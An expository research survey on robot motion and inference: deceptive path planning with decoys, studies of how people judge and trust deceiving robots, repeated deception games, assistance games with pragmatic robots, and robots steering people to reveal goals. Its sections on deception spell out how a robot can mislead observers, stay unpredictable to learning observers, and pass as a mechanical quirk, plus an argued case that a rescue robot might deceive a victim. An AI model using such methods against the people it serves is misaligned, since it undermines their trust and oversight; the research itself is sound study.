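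Suppose the robot in the earlier two-bottle example wants the right-hand bottle but swings its hand 1 unit to the left while moving 1 unit forward. The odds are again about 20 to 1, but they now favour the left-hand bottle, and the observer gives the right-hand one a probability of 0.05. If the hand stays on the midline between the bottles, the probability stays at 0.5.

Deception lengthens the path more than legibility does here. Swinging left and then finishing the reach makes the path about 25% longer than the straight one, while the same swing to the right added only 4%. Following the midline for 3 units and then turning adds about 12%. The deception ends as soon as the hand crosses the midline, because in this example the observer's belief depends only on the hand's current position. The planner therefore has to delay the crossing, which makes the last part of the motion more abrupt.

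Exaggeration lowers the observer's belief in the robot's real goal more than the other two strategies do. Dragan and colleagues write that it makes her "confidently wrong", whereas ambiguity can at best leave her undecided.

### Tests with observers

The second study compared the planner's exaggerated path for the disc, the animator's path, a typical novice's path and a straight line. Each of 234 people recruited online watched one path up to an early, middle or late point, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. All three deceptive paths produced significantly more wrong answers than the straight one.

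The novice's path worked best towards the end. It hovered around the decoy before leaving, and viewers used the word "hover" to describe it. The planner produces smooth paths and cannot make such sudden changes, so its path gave the goal away sooner. Of the people who saw the late video of the planner's path, 65% answered correctly. Overall, the planner's path did about as well as the animator's, although the equivalence test fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

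In the third study, 313 people judged the planner's three strategies at one of six points along the path. Exaggeration misled the most people, followed by ambiguity and then switching. The order of the last two partly reflects how people read ambiguous motion. Although the disc was moving straight up the middle, a surprising number were very confident that it was "clearly" heading for one goal. With switching, some people judged by the latest movement and others by the side where the disc had spent more time.

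Whether a decoy is the best choice depends on the layout. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) considers observers who can see only part of the area. In one case, a simulated agent does better by staying out of an observer's view than by misleading her with a decoy.

In the fourth study, 120 people guessed which bottle a real robot arm with seven joints was reaching for. The arm made either the planner's deceptive reach or a direct one. The deceptive reach again produced far more wrong answers. People explained their guesses in terms of efficiency, as the model predicts. One said that the first movement to the left would be inefficient if the robot were reaching for the other bottle. When the arm then turned towards that bottle, some kept their original answer and gave another reason for the turn, such as the arm adjusting its angle. A few guessed correctly from the start, but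 because of false ideas about how the arm worked.

### Trick or mechanical quirk?

The sixth study tested whether people think such a motion is deliberate. Twelve people each played a game in which the robot reached for one of two bottles and the player had to work out which one and steal it first, scoring more for being faster. The robot reached directly for each bottle in turn during two practice rounds, then made a deceptive reach in the real round.

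Seven of the twelve participants thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had designed the motion by hand, without the robot reasoning about what participants would infer. The remaining three gave a mechanical reason for the motion, and one said "it had to stretch its arm out".

On seven-point scales, people rated the robot as a significantly better adversary and significantly less trustworthy after the deceptive round. They also rated it as more engaging, but this increase was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. A small rise in perceived intelligence was not significant either. The changes looked larger among people who saw the deception as intentional, but this is only suggestive because there were just twelve participants across the two groups. One man who thought the robot had meant to deceive him trusted it as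 much as before because it had broken no rules. Others agreed that it had played fairly but trusted it less because they now knew it could trick them.

The three excuses matter for anyone who hopes that users will notice and report deception. The people who made them had all seen the arm reach directly for both bottles a few minutes earlier. The researchers had then moved the bottles slightly to leave some doubt about what the arm could do, and that doubt was enough for these people to excuse the odd movement. Seeing the movement repeatedly might not help users much either, because a mechanical quirk would also produce it every time.

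A supervisor would do better to have an engineer calculate whether the arm could have taken a direct path. She could also compare how it moves with and without an audience, since a mechanical limitation should show up in both cases. People who are asked whether a motion looked deliberate can also see intent where there was none. In the earlier tea-making experiment, some participants thought the robot was tricking them, even though its planner had no model of an observer.

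Later studies used larger groups and made the trick more obvious. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) programmed an arm to imitate the street vendors who repeatedly whisk a cone away from a customer before handing it over. Each of the 90 participants experienced both this teasing and a plain handover. Participants enjoyed the teasing version more, found it more engaging, and rated the robot as slightly more competent. They also rated it as much less reliable and less safe, and as less ethical, transparent and benevolent.

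Halving or doubling the length of the routine made no significant difference to these ratings, and people who got the cone felt no safer than those who didn't. Trust fell even though the deception was playful and they lost nothing by it. Kim and colleagues measured only first impressions, so they could not tell whether people would get used to the teasing or come to trust the robot even less.

Deception can also affect how people see other robots. In *Scammed By Robots* (2025), Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel recruited 48 people for a card game with two robots that looked like desk lamps. One robot "dealt" the cards and the other advised the player which card to pick. In one condition, the adviser gave nine good tips and then a bad one in a double-or-nothing round. The player lost everything, and the two robots turned to each other and celebrated. This left players with a worse view of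 the adviser and, at least for a time, of robots in general. In the comparison condition the adviser was right every time, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of being deceived from that of losing.

People may also blame someone other than the robot, like the two bottle-game players who credited a programmer. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked 498 people to each judge one of three written stories. Participants disapproved most of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed a guest, and many said that other people or organisations had also been deceptive. They generally approved of a care robot that told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would be home soon. Each type of deception had only one story, so the difference may be due to the stories themselves, since covert filming is objectionable whoever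 does it.

There is still little evidence on how people react when a robot deceives them. For *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, Esposito, Rossi and Rossi searched two databases in early 2024 for experiments in which a robot deliberately deceived people. Only 16 met their criteria, and the results ranged from lost trust to better engagement and performance.

### Deceiving the same person again

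A decoy works because the human observer expects an honest reach. If there are only two goals and she learns that the robot always suggests the wrong one, she can pick the other. Dragan and colleagues described the repeated encounter as a game. In each round, the robot either shows its true goal with a legible motion or suggests the decoy, and the human either trusts the motion or assumes the opposite. The table gives the human's payoff, and the robot's payoff is the negative of that number, so the game is zero-sum.

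| | Robot shows its true goal | Robot suggests the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Human trusts the motion | +1 | −1 |
| Human distrusts the motion | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the robot lies with probability $q$. Trusting it is worth $(1-q) - q = 1 - 2q$ to the human on average, and distrusting it is worth $2q - 1$. She should trust the robot if it lies less than half the time and distrust it if it lies more than that. Either way she gains and the robot loses. The robot's best strategy is to lie exactly half the time, at random, so that she does no better than chance whether or not she trusts it. Its motion then gives her no information about its goal, because she is equally likely to see a reach to the left whichever bottle it wants.

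The seventh study tested this on 51 people, each of whom watched six reaches by the disc. The video paused halfway through each reach so they could guess the goal, then played to the end to show the answer. One group always saw the disc exaggerate its motion towards a decoy, and another always saw ambiguous motion. For the third group, the disc used a decoy in the first round, when people would not yet expect deception, and then followed the half-and-half strategy.

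In the first round, the decoy fooled everyone who saw it, while ambiguous motion fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, the constant decoy fooled far fewer people, and significantly fewer than ambiguous motion did. Over all six rounds, the difference between the two strategies was not significant, possibly because the groups were small and the game was short.

The mixed strategy produced significantly more wrong answers overall than either of the others. In the sixth round people still tended to believe the motion, although it had already misled them three times. Part of the mixed strategy's advantage came from the sequence used. The disc's motion was deceptive in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6, so someone who always trusted it would have been wrong four times out of six. Dragan and colleagues expect the mixed and ambiguous strategies to become equally effective in a much longer game, with each fooling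 people about half the time.

A simple hypothetical example shows why occasional honest reaches help a robot deceive an observer. Suppose the observer starts as if she had already seen four honest reaches and one deceptive one, adds each new reach to her count, and trusts the robot as long as the honest reaches are ahead. A robot that always reaches deceptively fools her three times. The count is then tied at four, and after one more deceptive reach she bets against the robot and wins every round. With the sequence from the experiment, the count before the last round is six honest reaches to four deceptive ones. She has trusted the robot in every round, and the last reach fools her for the fourth time.

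This observer learns from experience how often the robot has been honest, but the robot can control that. She would do better if she considered when it was honest and what it stood to gain. She also needs to find out the robot's actual goal after each round, as the people in the study did, or she cannot count how often it was honest. Knowing that a motion is deceptive is most useful when there are only two possible goals, because with five it rules out just one.

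*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the contest to 400 rounds in a computer simulation. A neural network acted as the observer, guessing which of five destinations an agent was heading for from roughly the first half of its path. After each round, the network learned from the full path and the true destination. Established deceptive planning methods worked well at first but steadily became less effective because their paths hardly changed. An agent that adjusted its path after every round also fell behind, because it always responded to what the observer had already learned. Only an agent that planned for the observer's future learning kept misleading it, though its paths were slightly longer.

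Learning therefore protects an observer more reliably against a fixed trick than against an opponent that is also learning. However, these observers were neural networks that received the correct answer every time. People might learn more slowly, or notice things that a network would miss.

### Observers who expect less of the robot

Deception also depends on how efficient the observer expects the robot to be. In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021) model this expectation with a parameter $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is close to 0, the observer expects an almost perfectly efficient route, so even a small detour misleads her. As $\alpha$ grows, the agent has to go closer to the decoy to have the same effect. When $\alpha$ is very large, she learns nothing from the agent's path, as with $\beta = 0$ in the tea-and-coffee example, so the agent cannot deceive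 her. In their simulations, it then took the shortest route to its goal. Such an observer could not learn anything from legible motion either.

Their method applies to settings where actions have uncertain results. The agent must reach its true goal with the highest possible probability, and among the plans that do so it picks the most deceptive. For exaggeration, each step carries a cost of

$$1 + P(G^*) - \max_{G \neq G^*} P(G),$$

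which falls to 0 when the observer is certain of a decoy and rises to 2 when she is certain of the real goal. A standard optimisation technique, linear programming, then finds the plan with the lowest expected total. The planner of Dragan and colleagues, by contrast, can get stuck on a path that no small change would improve.

In a grid with obstacles, 320 people guessed the wrong goal about ten times as often with the new method as with the shortest path, and about twice as often as with the older planner. In a second grid with four goals and 240 people, the new method and the older planner did not differ significantly in how often people's first guess was wrong, but people were more likely to leave the real goal out of their top two guesses with the new method. Every move in these two grids had a predictable result, so the studies did not test how the method handles uncertainty.

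Savas and colleagues simulated a trip across Manhattan using real data on traffic speeds. The agent had to arrive on time with a probability of at least 0.8. When it had 40 minutes, it headed towards the decoy first, but when it had 30, it went straight to its destination. A tight deadline can therefore prevent deception, though here the designers set the deadline, not the observer.

### When a robot gains by deceiving

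The seven studies provide little evidence about a robot that is supposed to help. In most of them, people guessed where something was going, with nothing at stake. In the bottle game, the robot was an opponent, and misleading an opponent is a normal part of play. Nobody could switch the robot off or refuse to work with it, so the fall in trust is a change in people's ratings, not their behavior. In the repeated game, whatever one side won, the other lost, whereas an assistance game gives both players the same payoff.

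Earlier work on when a robot should deceive shows why this last difference matters. Wagner and Arkin's *Acting Deceptively* (2011) treats deception as false communication that tends to benefit the communicator, and derives two conditions for when a robot should use it. The robot's outcome must depend heavily on what the other party does, or it would gain little by influencing her. Their interests must also conflict, or the truth would serve them both. Of 1,000 simulated situations with random payoffs, 19.1% met both conditions.

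They then tested deception in a game of hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots. The hider knocked over markers on the way to one hiding place and then went to another. It escaped in 15 of 20 trials, and all five failures happened because it missed markers it meant to knock over. In a separate simulation, its success rate rose from 78% to 95% when it knew which sensors the seeker had. Every game was a single encounter, so the seeker could not learn.

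Wagner and Arkin's rule implies that a robot in an assistance game should never deceive the human, because their interests match completely. But the rule assumes that the human will act well on the truth. Wagner and Arkin suggest that a rescue robot might need to deceive a panicking victim to get him to cooperate. That robot's goal is what is best for the victim, and it would deceive him because it predicts that he will decide badly.

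## Cooking and block-building with a robot that reads human actions as teaching

In an assistance game, the robot tries to infer the person's goal from her actions, much as people in the robot-arm experiments tried to infer the robot's goal by watching it. A pragmatic robot assumes that she chooses her actions partly to teach it, as in the office-supplies example, while a literal robot assumes that she ignores what it might learn. The pragmatic robot can draw stronger conclusions from the same behaviour, but those conclusions may be wrong if she wasn't trying to teach it anything.

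### How teachers and learners read each other

The mathematics comes from cognitive science. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, modelled a teacher who knows the correct hypothesis $h$ and picks examples $d$, and a learner who sees only the examples:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}, \qquad P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

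The teacher favours examples that raise the learner's belief in the truth, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. The learner applies Bayes' rule, taking into account how the teacher chooses examples. Each equation contains the other, so a solution is a pair of teaching and learning strategies that satisfies both. One way to find it is to start with a teacher who picks true examples at random, work out what a learner would conclude, adjust the teacher to that learner, and repeat until nothing changes.

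A small example from Milli and Dragan's *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) illustrates the process. A robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass, and a person demonstrates a walk. Suppose at first that someone who allows walking on the grass uses grass and pavement equally often, while someone who forbids it always keeps to the pavement. If the robot initially considers the two equally likely and sees her on the pavement, it assigns a probability of 2/3 to the grass being forbidden.

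A teacher who knows this has a reason to use the grass more often when it is allowed. With $\alpha = 1$ she uses it 3/4 of the time, which makes walking on the pavement stronger evidence that the grass is forbidden, and the robot's belief that it is forbidden rises to 4/5. Further rounds raise this belief to 6/7, then 8/9, approaching 1. In the limit, the teacher always uses the grass when it is allowed, so the robot can be certain that it is forbidden when she walks on the pavement.

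Shafto and colleagues tested the model on 73 students with a game about a hidden rectangle. Eighteen first acted as teachers, marking points to help someone else locate the rectangle. Adjusted for area, 87% of the points they placed inside it were in the corners, and 97% of those they placed outside were close to its edge. Students who thought a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points near the corners, but students who had picked the points themselves did not. People therefore seem to consider how examples were chosen when drawing conclusions from them.

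### A shared kitchen

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, applied this idea to assistance games. The human in their model wants a meal, and she teaches the robot only as far as a better-informed robot will help her to get it. She is Boltzmann-rational:

$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s, b_R, a_R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b_R, a_H, a_R; \theta)\big)$$

In this formula $s$ is the state of the kitchen, $b_R$ is the robot's current belief about her goal, and $a_R$ is the action she sees the robot starting. $Q$ is the best result the team can expect if she responds with $a_H$. The robot then updates its belief with

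$$b_R'(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a_H \mid s, b_R, a_R; \theta)\, b_R(\theta).$$

The update resembles the one for tea and coffee, but there the value of each action was known in advance. In the kitchen, the value of her action depends on what the robot will do next, which depends on what it infers from the action. That inference depends on how likely she was to choose the action under each goal, which depends on the action's value. A planner therefore has to compute the values and the interpretation together. It works backwards from the last step, where there is no later behaviour to influence, and at each step finds a choice rule for her and an interpretation for the robot that are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues call the result a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium.

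The model assumes that the person can tell what the robot currently believes, apart from errors that appear as noise in her choices, and that she can recognise the robot's action soon after it starts. For the second assumption, the researchers cite Dragan and Srinivasa's work on arm motion. A robot that hides its goal would undermine both assumptions, because a person can't correct a false belief she doesn't know the robot holds.

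The test case, ChefWorld, has three ingredients. Soup needs toasted bread and puréed tomatoes, and no spinach. Salad needs toasted bread, chopped tomatoes and chopped spinach. Either partner can slice or chop, but only the robot can make toast or purée, so the human cannot finish either dish alone. She wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad.

She makes the same moves with either robot, and on her second turn she waits. The literal robot assumes that she acts as if the robot already knew the recipe. In that case she could want salad and still leave the spinach to the robot, so it learns little from her waiting and never discovers that she wants soup. The pragmatic robot reasons that a person who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make that clear. She didn't, so it concludes that she wants soup, and they complete the recipe.

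Fisac and colleagues also calculated how often the pair would succeed with four possible recipes, when the robot initially considered them equally likely:

| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal robot, human who ignores what it learns | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pragmatic robot, human who teaches | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

Teaching hardly helps if the human chooses almost at random. With $\beta = 2.5$, a pragmatic robot and an error-prone teacher do about as well as a literal robot and a flawless human who doesn't teach. But the human and the robot both change from one row to the other, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the robot's interpretation. The human is also simulated by a formula that behaves exactly as the pragmatic robot's model predicts, and a real cook might behave differently.

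### Making the calculation faster

Four recipes was close to the limit of what could be solved at the time. The standard method, from the original paper on assistance games, replaces the two players with an imaginary coordinator. The coordinator picks an action for the robot and a rule that gives the human's action for every possible goal. With $|A_H|$ human actions and $|\Theta|$ goals, there are $|A_H|^{|\Theta|}$ such rules. Three actions and six recipes give 729 rules to combine with each of the robot's actions.

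In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a way to search only over the robot's plans. The human knows everything, including her goal, so once the planner has fixed how the robot would respond to each of her actions, it can calculate her best choice directly. They proved that this method still finds the optimal pair of human and robot plans. It also works for an error-prone human, as long as the model specifies how an action's value affects her chance of choosing it.

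In a kitchen with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 394.5 seconds and the new one took 0.111. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in about a third of a second. With three ingredients, the standard method had found no solution after two hours, while the new one took five seconds.

In the solutions, the human taught the robot even though nobody had programmed her to. In one game, a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, while soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot begins with the meat. If the human wants soup, she adds tomatoes, which the sandwich doesn't need. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing. She would do better to add bread if she were working alone, but bread goes into both dishes and might confuse the robot. The pair can still finish the sandwich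 on the next turn by adding one portion of bread each.

Waiting meant soup in ChefWorld and a sandwich in this game, because its meaning depends on what the human would have done if she had wanted another dish. The robot can interpret waiting only by working that out, so a robot with an incomplete list of the possible dishes might misread it completely.

### Blocks, and a belief that cannot rise far enough

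A robot that interprets people literally can be impossible to redirect, even if the person never makes a mistake. Lazarski and Fisac show this with a human and a robot who take turns building a shape from four blocks. After one move each, one block sits on top of the other. The "wide" shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the "tall" shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correctly placed block adds 1 to their shared payoff, and each misplaced block subtracts 1.

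Their analysis builds up four levels of reasoning:

| Player | How it reasons |
|---|---|
| H0, a human who acts as if alone | Picks any move that suits her shape, at random if several do |
| R1, a literal robot | Applies Bayes' rule on the assumption that the human is H0 |
| H2, a human who teaches | Predicts how R1 would respond and chooses her move accordingly |
| R3, a pragmatic robot | Applies Bayes' rule on the assumption that the human is H2 |

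Only R3 acts in the real game. It works through the other three in simulation.

Let $b$ be the robot's initial probability that she wants the wide shape, and suppose she puts her block at the side. Even a perfectly rational H0 would always do this for the wide shape, but would do it half the time for the tall shape, where either position is equally good. The literal robot's new belief is therefore

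$$P(\text{wide} \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling, because raising $\beta$ cannot push the belief above it. A ceiling appears whenever every move that suits the true goal also suits another goal. The grass example has the same form. With $b = 1/2$ for "keep off", the formula gives the 2/3 that the robot reached in the first round.

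Now let $b$ be 0.2, which makes the ceiling 1/3. If she places her block at the side, the robot still thinks the tall shape is twice as likely, so it completes that shape by putting the last block on top. If she places her block on top, which nobody would do for the wide shape, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall one and completes it with a block at the side. She gets the tall shape either way, and the same happens whenever $b$ is below 1/3, because the ceiling is then below one half.

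The pragmatic robot escapes by considering how a teacher would choose between moves that are otherwise equally good. For this step, the literal robot that the teacher imagines has to be slightly unreliable. With $b = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$ for the imagined robot, its response makes her moves worth the following:

| Her move | Value if she wants the wide shape | Value if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
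| Block at the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Block on top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to put her block on top, since that removes the imagined robot's doubt and makes a mistake less likely. A reliable teacher would therefore put her block at the side only if she wanted the wide shape. When R3 sees a block at the side, it concludes that she wants the wide shape, however unlikely it thought that shape before, and adds the last block beside it.

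If the imagined robot never made mistakes, it would build the tall shape after either move, so her two moves would be equally good for each goal and she could not use them to signal which one she had. When the imagined robot's $\beta$ is 5, the better move is better by only about 0.07 for either shape. The real human also has to be fairly reliable. Under the same formulas with $b = 0.2$, a block at the side raises R3's belief in the wide shape to 0.71 if her own $\beta$ is 5, but only to 0.31 if it is 1, which is no higher than the literal robot's maximum.

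### When one round of reasoning is enough

Lazarski and Fisac proved that in some games this short chain of reasoning gives an optimal strategy pair for the whole game, however long it lasts. Every goal must have at least one best move for the teaching human, and no move may be best for two goals. After her move, the pair must still be able to achieve as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The result holds in the limit where both players are perfectly rational. They also give a fast algorithm that checks the conditions on best moves and, if the game meets them, lists which moves signal which goal.

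Many games do not meet these conditions. In the office-supplies example, the human has only three possible moves, but $\theta$ can take infinitely many values, and at $\theta = 0.49$ her signal lowers her payoff by 0.02. Lazarski and Fisac leave to future work games in which one move suits several goals.

The researchers describe the pragmatic robot as "one-step corrigible". In AI safety, corrigible usually describes a system that lets people correct it or shut it down. In the block game, it means that the human's next move is enough to make the robot pursue her actual goal, whatever it believed before. This is narrower than accepting shutdown, because the game has no off switch and the robot responds to her move only as evidence about a goal it already considered possible. If she wanted neither shape, or wanted the robot to stop building, she could not communicate that through any move in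 the game. The analysis leaves out unusual moves, such as putting a block far away from the others. The researchers expect that a robot would typically lose confidence after such a move and do nothing.

### Is it safer to take people literally?

A pragmatic robot relies on people to teach. If they don't, it may do worse than a literal one. Milli and Dragan proved that in any game with a shared payoff $U$, the four combinations of partners rank as follows:

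$$U(\text{teacher, pragmatic}) \ge U(\text{teacher, literal}) \ge U(\text{non-teacher, literal}) \ge U(\text{non-teacher, pragmatic})$$

The proof takes one step for each inequality. A pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a teacher, so a literal one cannot do better with her. A teacher adapts to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as someone who doesn't teach. The literal robot is by definition the best partner for a non-teacher, so a pragmatic one cannot do better with that person. The team therefore does no better when the robot mistakes a non-teacher for a teacher than when it makes the opposite mistake.

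The block game shows what is at stake. Suppose that 80% of people want the tall shape, as a robot with $b = 0.2$ expects, and that nobody makes mistakes. Then the average payoffs are:

| | Person acts as if alone | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is worth 2 to 80% of people and 0 to the rest. The pragmatic robot always builds the shape a teacher wants. But a person who wants the tall shape and isn't teaching puts her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wide shape. With these numbers, the pragmatic robot is the better choice only if more than half of people teach.

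How many people actually teach is an empirical question. Milli and Dragan used data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people recruited online. Each person moved through a grid towards a goal, over tiles of three colours, each of which was either safe or lost them points. Some people only tried to score well. Others knew that another person would learn from their route and that the learner's score would earn them a bonus. This second group was more likely to visit several safe colours or walk in loops over them. Milli and Dragan then had literal and pragmatic robots infer from each route which colours were safe.

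As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with non-teachers than the literal robot did with teachers. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot when both worked with teachers, although this difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot did better when a computer model of a teacher produced the routes, so its weaker result with real teachers came from the difference between them and the model.

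Part of that difference arose because some people in the teaching group didn't behave like teachers. The teaching model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In a simulation with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways that Milli and Dragan could not identify.

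Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic robot by giving it a blend of the two models. The blend fitted the teachers' routes far better than either model alone, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They also constructed an example in which a model that predicts behaviour better leads to worse inferences. The example has two goals and an ambiguous action, taken once by a person with the first goal and twice by people with the second. The more accurate model treats the action as equally likely under either goal, while the less accurate one treats it as twice as likely under the second, which happens to match the data. The robot assumes that the goals are equally common, although the second occurs twice as often in the data, and the less accurate model's error offsets this mistake. Designers therefore have to check a robot's inferences as well as its predictions.

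Other evidence on teaching is limited. In simulations with four recipes, Malik and colleagues found that the human and robot made the right dish more than 90% of the time if the human taught. If she didn't, they succeeded about 70% of the time when she was rational and 40% when she was error-prone. A pilot study with 12 people gave some evidence that people teach a virtual robot, but the researchers had told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching, and ten had technical backgrounds.

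Lazarski and Fisac reply that people's control over the outcome matters too, not only robustness to a wrong model. A pragmatic robot gives people more control because it responds more strongly to what they do, whether or not its model is accurate. The block game supports this up to a point. A person who wants the wide shape has no move that will get the literal robot to build it. When the pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape, a different move would have produced the right one, and the person can use that move next time if she discovers what it is.

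This reply doesn't contradict the theorem, but it judges a robot by what people could achieve with it, while Milli and Dragan look at what people do achieve. The reply's standard suits a robot that the same person uses every day, because she has time to learn how it interprets her. It is less suited to a stranger who uses the robot once, especially if the wrong shape would have serious consequences. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method on simulated humans, so we don't yet know whether real people would find the right move. Milli and Dragan draw the opposite lesson, that people might find it easier to learn to teach simpler robots.

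### Agreeing on a code

Even a person who wants to teach may use a different code from the one the robot expects. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person can press a blue button or a red one, and the robot then picks up a blue or a red object. Pressing the blue button for the blue object seems natural, but pressing it for the red object works just as well if both the person and the robot expect it. Both codes are equilibria, and the mathematics gives no reason to choose one over the other.

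Shafto and colleagues noticed the same problem in human teaching and addressed it by specifying where the reasoning starts, since each starting point leads to a single solution. Lazarski and Fisac start from H0, the human who acts as if alone. They regard the resulting code as a focal point, Thomas Schelling's term for a choice that people converge on because it stands out, such as meeting at noon. The block game makes one code stand out because the reverse code would interfere with the task, as a block on top spoils the wide shape. The buttons don't affect the task in this way, so starting from H0 leaves the choice of code open.

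Partners who meet repeatedly can learn a code. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the human's goal may change from round to round. In each round she acts, the assistant responds without seeing the goal, and both then see how well the round went, but they never discuss what her actions mean.

In the proposed solution, the human works out a good code from the goals she has had so far and plays her part in it, while the assistant learns by trial and error how best to respond. The assistant has to learn again every time she changes the code, so she should change it rarely and the assistant should adapt quickly. The pair is guaranteed to earn at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of what the best fixed code would have earned, minus a loss per round that shrinks towards zero over many rounds. No efficient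 method can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most theorists doubt.

The guarantee holds only if the human follows the algorithm too, which a person in a kitchen will not do. It also requires the sequence of goals to be fixed in advance, so that what she wants tomorrow doesn't depend on how the assistant behaved today. The division of work still makes sense for people, who may find it easier to stick to one way of signalling than to keep up with a robot that changes its interpretation.

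### Steering people towards a revealing choice

A robot can also learn a person's goal quickly without relying on her to teach, by arranging matters so that her next ordinary action will reveal it. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, built a planner that does this. It looks for what they call critical decision points, which are situations where people with different goals would do different things next. The planner scores a situation $s$, after a history of actions $H$, by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

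$$M(s,H) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar\pi_{g_i}(\cdot \mid s,H),\ \bar\pi_{g_j}(\cdot \mid s,H)\big)$$

Here $\bar\pi_g$ gives the probability of each next action for someone with goal $g$, averaged over the different ways of pursuing it, and $D$ measures how much two such sets of probabilities differ. If people would turn right whatever their goal, the score is zero and the robot learns nothing from watching her.

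In the main test, a human and a robot take turns to prepare one of 30 recipes, many of which start in the same way. The robot looks four moves ahead and prefers actions that are useful for many recipes and lead the human to a choice that reveals which one she is making. For example, if the recipe is probably either a parfait or oatmeal, the robot might fetch a spoon, which both need. She then has to fetch either sugar or salt, and if she fetches sugar, the robot can infer that she is making a parfait. By doing the shared steps itself, the robot leaves her with the steps that differ between recipes.

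The recipes took 18.7 steps on average. With this planner, simulated pairs needed 0.70 extra steps. They needed 9.46 extra steps with a version that ignored the history of actions, and 11.0 with a robot that mostly followed its best guess without trying to steer the human. A third alternative, which chose the actions it expected to change its beliefs the most, needed 7.02 extra steps. It often settled on a guess too early, as in a trial with a real robot arm, for instance, where it fetched an onion for a smoothie.

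These results depend on humans behaving as the planner assumes. The simulated cooks followed the same recipe models used to train the robot's goal predictor, and their goals never changed. In the two trials with a real arm, one of the researchers played the human. Like the pragmatic robots, the planner needs a complete list of the recipes the person might want, but it doesn't require the person to think about what the robot will learn.

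The robot's preference for shared steps has a drawback for the person, though. She cannot infer the robot's guess from a spoon that suits both dishes, as she could from a legible motion. The robot therefore learns about her first, and she may see that it guessed wrong only when it commits to an ingredient.

Ghose and colleagues also used the method against an opponent. In a game of hide-and-seek, a robot tried to catch another robot that a researcher was driving along one of several secret routes. The seeker let the hider see it, which made the hider flee towards a decision point. The seeker then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider turned. It caught the hider in 27 time steps on average, compared with 51 when it only chased and 66 when it searched at random. The method therefore works even when a person tries to conceal her goal. If a robot fetched her a spoon in a kitchen,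 she could not tell whether it was only helping or also setting up her next choice.

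## Self-driving cars that show or conceal what they are optimising for

The kitchen robots had to learn what a person wanted, whereas a passenger in a self-driving car has to learn what the car is trying to achieve. If the car must change lanes quickly to make a turn, it may brake hard to pull in behind another vehicle. The braking may frighten her unless she knows that the car puts safety far above speed and so expects it.

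A passenger would probably work out a self-driving car's priorities after enough journeys. A car with a model of how she learns could teach her those priorities sooner, but could also use that model to mislead her.

### Choosing which manoeuvres to show

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, designed a simulated car that teaches by example. The car scores a drive $\xi$ by

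$$R(\xi;\theta) = \theta^\top \phi(\xi),$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ lists five features of the drive (closeness to another car, acceleration, change of speed, turning and distance from the goal) and $\theta$ gives their weights. The model assumes that the passenger knows the features but not the weights.

The car always drives in the way that scores best under its true weights $\theta^*$, but how much this reveals depends on the traffic. On an empty road, a pushy car and a timid one drive almost identically. With another car alongside, the pushy one speeds up and cuts in, while the timid one slows down. The car therefore teaches by choosing the traffic situations $E_1,\dots,E_n$ in which she sees it drive:

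$$\max_{E_1,\dots,E_n} P(\theta^* \mid \xi_{E_1},\dots,\xi_{E_n})$$

It first picks the situation that would most raise her belief in the true weights, then keeps adding whichever one would raise it most, up to a total of ten.

Earlier work on teaching machines assumed an exact learner, which rules out any weights under which the observed path is not the best possible. People can't do this because they can't see exact positions or tell a perfect path from a nearly perfect one. Huang and colleagues therefore also modelled imperfect learners, who compare the path they saw with the path that each candidate set of weights $\theta$ would have produced. One kind of learner discards $\theta$ only if the distance $d$ between the two paths exceeds a tolerance. Another keeps every $\theta$ but multiplies its probability by a factor proportional to $e^{-\lambda d}$.

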